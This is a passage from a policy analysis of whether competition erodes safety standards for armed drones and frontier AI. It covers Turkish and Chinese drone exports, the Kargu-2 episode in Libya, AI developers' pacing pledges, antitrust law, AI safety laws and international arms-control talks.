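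Researchers disagree about the effects of armed drones. Schwartz, Chin and Bartos (2025), in *How Drones Make Civil Wars Worse*, argue that drones have made civil wars longer, deadlier and harder to end. Yet Schwartz, Fuhrmann and Horowitz, in *Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, Or Are They Counterproductive?*, found that countries with armed drone programmes saw significantly less terrorism between 2001 and 2019. Both findings could be right, since a weapon may deter small attacks in one country and prolong a full-scale war in another. But because both concern the effects of having drones, neither can show whether a drone sold under stricter conditions would have done less harm, so we can't tell from them whether to blame lower standards or wider supply.

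Sudan's civil war shows that one country's refusal to supply arms can achieve little when many others are willing to supply them. According to SIPRI, Belarus, Iran, Kyrgyzstan, Turkey and the UAE between them supplied the Sudanese armed forces with armed drones, armoured vehicles and transport aircraft, and an unidentified sixth supplier provided a combat aircraft.

### Europe and Russia

European governments want both export revenue and high standards. EU member states supplied 28% of the world's arms exports in 2021–25, mostly to countries outside the Union. Under common criteria, binding since 2008, they must consider human rights and regional stability, but each government issues its own licences and can interpret the criteria loosely. During these years the EU tried both to align its members' export policies and to make its arms industry more competitive. The European Parliamentary Research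 Service (2025) describes both large investments in drone production and the Parliament's calls for transparency and respect for international law.

Russia has lost more business than any other large exporter, mainly because Algeria, China and Egypt bought much less, and it has few big orders pending. If lost sales drive sellers to relax their standards, Russia should be the most likely to do so. It agreed in January 2021 to send drones to Myanmar, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Combat Drones Made in China Are Coming to a Conflict Near You*. But it is hard to find a standard of restraint that Russia has abandoned. It holds that existing international law is enough to govern autonomous weapons.

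### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known exported weapon with autonomous functions is the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitors the arms embargo, described a 2020 offensive by the Tripoli government against Khalifa Haftar's forces. It wrote that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's convoys and retreating troops, and that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without needing a data link to an operator. Newspapers reported this as possibly the first time a robot had hunted people on its own.

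The panel established that Turkey had broken the embargo by sending the Kargu-2 to Libya. It did not state that any Kargu-2 was operating autonomously when it attacked, or that one had killed anybody. Some coverage applied the panel's phrase "significant casualties" to Haftar's soldiers, but in context it refers to losses among air-defence systems. Long-range rockets and howitzers were also used in the offensive, so investigators would have struggled to determine which weapon had caused which death.

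Turkish military sources told Al-Monitor (2021) that the drones flew themselves to the target area and that operators on the ground then decided whether to strike. Demir also denied any autonomous attack, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, though he acknowledged that Turkey had the technology to build a weapon capable of one. Outsiders cannot easily check these accounts because a Kargu-2 looks the same whether or not a person is steering it, as the analyst Zachary Kallenborn pointed out in an article reproduced in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case for the Red Cross.

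The embargo breaches are stronger evidence of low standards than the autonomy. The panel held Turkey responsible for a long list of transfers to one side, and the UAE, Russia, Jordan and Egypt for transfers to the other, though the Security Council's resolution bound all five. Turkey had a commercial interest, since Libyan officials had asked their central bank to send a Turkish arms group payments of up to €169.9 million. But Turkey also wanted an ally in Tripoli and offshore gas concessions, and its opponents wanted Haftar to win, so they were competing more over Libya than over arms customers.

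### Selling autonomy

Exporters like to advertise a weapon as "combat-proven", and Turkish drones gained much of their reputation in Libya and in Azerbaijan's 2020 war with Armenia. A combat record is useful evidence of reliability, because an enemy tests equipment in ways that a manufacturer may not. But sellers publish film of the strikes that worked, and few buyers learn how many drones missed, failed or hit the wrong people. Because a combat record helps sell weapons, manufacturers also have a commercial reason to want a new system used in a war early, before anyone has measured its errors.

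At an Istanbul arms fair in July 2025, STM, which makes the Kargu drone, showed a film of six Kargus attacking together. They detected a mock vehicle and a group of people and divided the targets among themselves, with three drones attacking each. STM (2025) advertises that each drone can make "its own decisions without relying on a central command unit", but does not mention whether a person approves the final dive. In 2021 Turkish officials had insisted that people always gave that order. STM now presents independence from human direction as a selling point, which suggests that it expects customers to want it. However, an advertisement is weak evidence of what the weapon can do in battle, and Turkey's rules on human control may not have changed.

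Claims about China's arms exports call for similar caution. In 2019 the US defense secretary, Mark Esper, said that China was exporting some of its most advanced drones to the Middle East, and that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones advertised as capable of full autonomy, including lethal strikes. His claim about autonomy described the manufacturers' advertising, and his own government was competing with China and trying to sell more drones. There is good public evidence that Middle Eastern states bought armed Chinese drones, but not that any of those drones has selected its own target.

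### China's private suppliers

American officials often cite China to explain why the United States must move faster or sell more. China's leaders likewise use the United States as the standard their armed forces must match and then surpass. President Xi Jinping has urged the People's Liberation Army (PLA) to adopt AI faster, and his government encourages the PLA to buy from civilian companies.

In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 2,857 AI-related contract notices that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. State-owned firms and military research institutes were still the largest suppliers, but of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, 243 were companies that reported no state ownership. Many of those companies probably have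 informal ties to the state. The data exclude classified purchases, and the contracts were small, averaging about $256,000 where the notice gave a value.

The most successful of these companies was iFlytek Digital, which won 20 contracts, including one for speech processing and translation and another for a decision-support system. It has close ties to iFlytek, a voice-recognition company that the United States put on a trade blacklist in 2019 and that has helped with state surveillance in Xinjiang and Tibet. JOUAV, which won 12 contracts, makes drones and claims customers in 40 countries. PIESAT sells satellite analysis and automatic target recognition. Tengden supplied the PLA's Rocket Force with the TB-001, an armed drone that has flown reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. This sale was one of the first known in which a company not owned by the state sold the PLA a complete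 weapons system.

Defense One (2025) concluded from the same research that China was trying to "trick consumers around the world" into supporting its military, because most of these suppliers are not under American sanctions. That goes well beyond the evidence, since a company can sell drones to both farmers and an army without deceiving either, as many American companies do.

The PLA appears to be in a hurry too. CSET later studied what the PLA asks suppliers to build and found many requests with short development times, which allow quick and fairly cheap experiments. The Decoder compares the approach to American programmes such as Replicator, the Pentagon's effort to field large numbers of cheap drones. But some of the PLA's purchases concern reliability. Beijing Jiaotong University won a contract for tools to analyse uncertainty in machine learning and check the results, and Tsinghua University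 won one for software that generates deceptive virtual targets for drones, which could help testers find weaknesses. One cannot tell from contract titles whether the PLA would delay a system that failed.

Chinese AI developers have made safety promises similar to those of their American competitors, but these promises do not stop a company from supplying an army. Zhipu signed the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024, and 17 companies, including DeepSeek, signed a domestic set on testing, security and transparency that December.

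DeepSeek's licence for V3, a model it released in December 2024, prohibited military use. A month later the company released its next major model, R1, under a standard open licence with no such restriction, and it has since used that licence for newer versions of V3. Programmers prefer licences without special conditions, so DeepSeek may have dropped the ban to attract users. That would count as erosion, but the company has not given this as its reason. The ban was probably unenforceable against the PLA. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, studied hundreds of procurement tenders involving DeepSeek's models and found that private companies had won most of the installation work. Because anyone can download the models, those companies would not have needed DeepSeek's help.

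These cases complicate the argument, common among American developers, that refusing military work gives China the advantage. The PLA already has capable suppliers and free models, and it gains no more of either when an American company refuses to sell to the Pentagon. A refusal might slow the Pentagon down, but other American suppliers have so far prevented that.

### American AI for export

The United States now promotes AI exports. President Trump's executive order of July 2025 created the American AI Exports Program, which helps groups of companies sell "full-stack" packages of chips, data centres, models and applications. The order's stated aims include reducing other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026), an under secretary said that American leadership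 "depends on our ability to export our AI to allies". The first call for proposals ran from 1 April to 30 June 2026.

The programme mainly covers civilian technology, and most buyers will want it for hospitals, banks and government offices. But the same package can search police records as well as medical ones, and a government that runs its public services on American chips and models will find it as hard to switch suppliers as one whose air force flies American jets.

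The order requires packages to comply with existing export controls and rules on end users. The secretary of commerce consults the secretaries of state, war and energy before approving a package, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*. The programme therefore keeps the government's checks on who may buy, and by that measure it has not lowered standards. Developers' own usage policies could add further limits, such as bans on mass surveillance, unless a foreign government negotiates their removal, as the Pentagon did.

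Approved packages may also get priority in export licensing, along with government help in finding customers and finance, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Faster licensing isn't necessarily less careful, but the same department promotes these packages and licenses many of the chips in them, so officials who doubt a buyer will have to object to a sale that their own secretary has chosen to promote.

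## Can shared rules remove the pressure to cut corners?

A rule that bound every competitor could change a company's incentives in three ways. It could reduce what the company gains by cutting a corner, raise what it loses if something goes wrong, or reassure it that its rivals will be careful too. Reassurance alone would not have been enough in the earlier two-firm example, because each firm did better by skipping its tests whatever the other did.

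In the same example, better inspection lowers the penalty needed to deter a company from skipping a test. The penalty has to exceed 21.8 if only an accident can expose a skipped test, 8.72 if inspectors catch half of skipped tests, and 4.36 if they catch all of them.

### Promises among the companies

On 12 September 2026 the leaders of the four biggest American developers endorsed a slower pace of AI development within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Dario Amodei published his essay on pacing in the morning. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman agreed at lunchtime, and in the evening Demis Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Altman had also told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in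 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company.

These endorsements included no limits on the pace of AI development, inspections or penalties, so they could only change what each company expected of the others. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, describes a prisoner's dilemma in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wanted to slow down without some assurance that the other would not take advantage. Martin adds that the stock market discourages restraint, since AI shares fell after the announcements.

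The companies may also have wanted to head off action by Congress. Berkowitz thought that putting safety first in public might be their only way to avoid a "crackdown" that was not on their terms. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Both have partly done so. OpenAI paused some training eight days later, and Anthropic postponed its next training run in November. But each company decided for itself, and no rival was required to do the same.

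Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are now trying to create a more durable arrangement through a shared standards body. OpenAI confirmed the plan on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, the body would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, spell out how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit auditors.

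*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the planned body is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. FINRA is a private body, but federal law requires most brokers to join it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. A broker whom FINRA expels loses the right to trade with the public, whereas a developer that left a purely voluntary body could keep selling its models.

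The White House had drafted an order for a public-private regulator, which would have been closer to FINRA. 李 writes that the plan stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it, and that officials told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. The planners do not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or most developers of open models. Some people in the industry also fear that the body's standards will become a barrier for smaller competitors.

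OpenAI went further on 30 November, when Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people in *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit lies, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

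It does suggest a measure, perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text. If a model reads a passage one word at a time and gives each correct next word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. In general, perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of those probabilities, and a lower score means a better predictor. Perplexity takes little computation, and an auditor could check it on a text that the developer had not seen. However, scores depend on the text and on how a model splits it into pieces. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at tasks such as hacking without making it better at predicting text, so a developer could stay within a perplexity limit and still build a more dangerous system.

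None of these plans includes a Chinese developer. Berkowitz found no similar alarm in China, and the safety commitments that Chinese companies signed in 2024 do not cover how fast they develop AI. Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, because otherwise projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. If the lead is six months, American companies that trusted one another could spend up to six months on safety. An agreement among them would stop them from wasting the lead by racing one another, but would not lengthen it.

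### The antitrust problem

Competitors that agree to slow down may be breaking the law. By 21 September, AI users in Florida and California had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google for publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier" (Law360, *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*). The plaintiffs argue that a coordinated slowdown could harm paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

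A 1978 Supreme Court ruling makes a safety defence difficult. The National Society of Professional Engineers had banned its members from bidding against one another on price, and argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous engineering. The court rejected a defence based on "the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable". The engineers' argument was very close to the claim that competition erodes AI safety, so developers could prove that claim and still lose in court.

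The companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, which the Trump administration dismissed as a way to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions together (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse", though they want structured safety talks. The suspicion is reasonable because a joint slowdown would protect the companies that are already ahead, but the danger could still be real.

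Most lawyers who have commented see a middle way. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published anonymous answers from antitrust experts of varied political views. Nearly all opposed a special antitrust exemption, and one recalled that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that suppress competition. But many wanted official guidance, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it intends to challenge their plan. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, thinks existing law already leaves more room for coordination than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

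Sharing test methods and incident reports is probably safe under antitrust law, since it does not restrict what anyone sells. An agreement on release dates is much riskier. So is a joint refusal to supply the Pentagon unless it accepts limits on surveillance, because courts treat some collective refusals to deal as boycotts. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington who had jointly refused court-appointed work until the city raised their fees. Developers with an ethical objection would have a better argument than those lawyers did, but few general counsels would want to test it against the government. It is more cautious for each developer to negotiate alone, but the Pentagon was able to replace Anthropic because developers did so.

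### Safety laws

A law avoids the antitrust problem and can apply to companies that would never join a voluntary body. California, New York and the European Union have each passed one.

| Law | Main duties for frontier developers | Maximum fine | Military use |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report serious incidents | $1 million per violation | Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity |
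| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar, with 72 hours to report an incident | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeated violation | A state cannot regulate federal military operations |
| EU AI Act, with fines for general-purpose models since August 2026 | Test the most capable models, reduce serious risks and report incidents | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes |

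SB 53 penalizes developers for breaking their safety frameworks but not for weakening them. A developer may loosen its framework if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. The law allows changes like Anthropic's removal of its implied promise to pause, but it makes them public, so customers, employees and legislators can object.

The fines are also small. At its third-quarter rate in 2026, Anthropic took in about $180 million a day, and the European maximum fine would cost it about eleven days of revenue. That is a serious sum, but it is far below the fine of 44% of the market that the two-firm example requires even with perfect inspection. The European Commission's power to restrict or recall a model is a stronger deterrent because it can take away the sales a company hoped to gain by hurrying.

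OpenAI now supports more regulation. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), its head of global affairs wrote that AI which speeds up AI research "demands more than voluntary commitments" and called for mandatory national rules for the few best-resourced developers. He also endorsed two California bills on independent safety assessors and AI auditors, and said the company had changed its mind about some bills after the recent jump in capabilities. However, OpenAI's Brockman had helped finance a political fund that campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, while Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side.

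*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares the three main proposals by members of Congress, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

The three proposals differ in how directly they would change a developer's incentives. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, so a company that skipped its tests could not profit from reaching the market first. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for harm that their models unintentionally cause to others. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities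 grow, the only measure of the three proposals that directly addresses the fear of slowing down alone. Most of its provisions would not take effect for 18 months.

The Pentagon would benefit indirectly from any of these rules, because it mostly buys models that developers also sell to the public. A model that has passed a serious test for cyberattacks or loss of control is also safer for an army to use. But the Commerce Department does not direct military operations, so its approval would not settle whether a model is accurate enough to choose targets. If a law applies on "release", its drafters also need to say whether that includes delivering a version made only for classified networks to a single government customer.

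Defence authorisation acts, which Congress passes every year, do cover military use. The act for fiscal year 2024 requires the defence secretary to tell Congress within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09, and the next year's act requires annual reports until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. These provisions make it harder to lower a standard without Congress noticing, provided members read the reports, but they do not forbid anything. In 2026 a Senate panel approved further rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association, and the Banks–Gillibrand bill would require large suppliers to report dangerous behaviour by their models. Neither proposal binds the Pentagon until Congress enacts it.

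### Who controls the company

Some developers have tried to change their incentives through their legal form. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law, so their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. This gives directors a legal defense for cautious but unprofitable decisions, such as a delay, but seldom requires them to make one. Only shareholders with a large enough stake, not members of the public, can sue to enforce the balance, and courts defer to directors who made an informed decision without a conflict of interest.

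A company can also give up its status as a public benefit corporation. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI, which had started as one in Nevada, had quietly dropped the status by May 2024.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a stronger safeguard. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, and besides their role under the safety framework, they can choose a majority of the board. But when Anthropic set up the Trust, it let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the rules without the trustees' consent.

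OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appoints the directors of its operating company and can remove them, although it held only about 26% of the shares after the October 2025 restructuring. The foundation's safety committee can halt a release. Under an agreement with Delaware's attorney general, directors who decide safety and security questions must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits. On paper, this removes the commercial incentive from the decisions where it does the most harm, but directors still know that the foundation's wealth depends on the company's value.

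No public record shows either body blocking a release or a sale that managers wanted. The nearest case is OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023. The nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, and reinstated him five days later after more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft. An outside law firm later concluded that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development, but the episode still shows that a board's legal power may have little effect if staff and investors can take the business elsewhere.

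In a second case, OpenAI's nonprofit structure did change a commercial plan. The company had intended to free its business from the nonprofit's control, which investors wanted, but abandoned that part of the plan in May 2025 after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The restraint came from officials who can enforce charity law, which may be why it held.

A stock-market listing adds pressure both to cut corners and to keep safety commitments. Investors now judge Anthropic's managers every day, and the fall in AI shares in September suggests that a slowdown can be expensive, even though Anthropic's own shares rose after it announced its November delay. But a listed company that misleads investors about safety risks lawsuits. Listing also makes the public benefit duty easier to enforce. Shareholders of an unlisted Delaware company need 2% of the shares to sue over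 it, or $20 billion of stock if the company is worth $1 trillion. In a listed company, $2 million of stock is enough. An activist fund could afford that, though it would still have to persuade a court.

None of these structures determines whether a developer should supply an army. A trustee who believes democracies need better weapons could approve a contract that another trustee would reject.

### International talks on military AI

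Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. An expert group had a mandate to draft elements of an agreement by consensus and report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. Many delegations favour banning weapons that cannot comply with the law of war and limiting the targets, duration and area of operation of the rest.

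The talks on autonomous weapons work by consensus, so any government can block the text. Consensus also encourages definitions that require little of the strongest states. In a 2022 paper for the talks, China proposed to ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but its criteria for that label included being impossible to stop once started. Few generals would want such a weapon, and a drone with an off switch would escape the ban. The United States and Russia have long preferred to rely on existing law. Even if governments agreed on a new protocol, it would bind only the states that ratified it.

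The UN General Assembly can act by majority. In November 2025, 156 states in its disarmament committee voted for a resolution urging progress towards an agreement, and five voted against, including the United States and Russia. Such resolutions have no legal force. They show how isolated the opponents are, but that isolation has not so far changed what the opponents build.

Governments face weaker demands at a separate series of summits on responsible military AI. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a non-binding list of 20 principles, Reuters reported. The principles include human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command, and testing. The United States and China declined. About 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed a similar document in Seoul in 2024. According to Reuters, the Dutch defence minister,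 Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries remain unrestricted.

The American refusal looks like the erosion of a commitment between 2024 and 2026, but military rivalry may not be the main cause. The US administration changed in that period, and the new one distrusts international rules on AI in general. The principles closely resemble rules the Pentagon already has, so endorsing them would have required little of it, and refusing them did not directly lower its standards.

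### Rules that bind only those who accept them

The main objection to all these remedies is that careful companies and countries will accept them while careless ones will not. A treaty could then disarm only the careful ones. The history of landmines partly supports both sides of this argument. When the same UN convention failed to ban antipersonnel mines in 1996, Canada and its partners negotiated a separate treaty. More than 160 states have joined it, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. Even so, the legal trade in these mines almost disappeared, partly because of the treaty and partly because the United States had stopped exporting them in 1992.

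Then, as the threat from Russia grew, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced in 2025 that they were leaving the treaty, because they did not want to give up a defensive weapon that Russia used freely. States that felt safe had kept the rule for more than two decades, and the first to abandon it were those that felt threatened.

A ban on mines is also easier to verify than a limit on autonomy. An inspector can count mines in a warehouse, but nobody can tell by looking at a drone like the Kargu-2 whether a person or software chooses its targets, and a software update can change that overnight. Inspectors could examine records instead of the weapon. A government could require tamper-resistant logs of who authorised each strike and share test procedures with other members. Such records would help honest states reassure one another and help investigators after an incident, but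 they would do much less against a state determined to cheat in wartime.

Limits on training frontier models may be easier to check. Training requires huge data centres, which draw a lot of power and contain specialised chips from very few manufacturers. Inspectors could monitor the chips and each site's computing use. But they would also have to tell training from ordinary use, and better algorithms would let a cheat train a capable model with less computing. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that the world still lacks the technical tools to check such limits. Rivals can sometimes agree before full verification exists if the commitment is narrow and clearly in both their interests. In November 2024, for example, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

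The other reply is that rules need to cover only enough sellers to make evasion difficult. The United States and the European Union together supplied about 70% of the world's major arms exports in 2021–25. If they attached the same conditions to fighter jet sales, a buyer would have few good alternatives, and neither would lose the sale to the other. Turkey and China lead the United States in armed drones, so a coalition would need at least one of them, and probably both, for a refusal to have much effect on a government like Sudan's.

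Only a handful of companies can build the best frontier models, which should make a coalition easier to form than it is among drone makers. But if Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all insisted on the same limit, the Pentagon could still turn to xAI, and it could punish the others as it punished Anthropic. A limit that Congress wrote into the Pentagon's purchasing rules would apply no matter which company won the contract.
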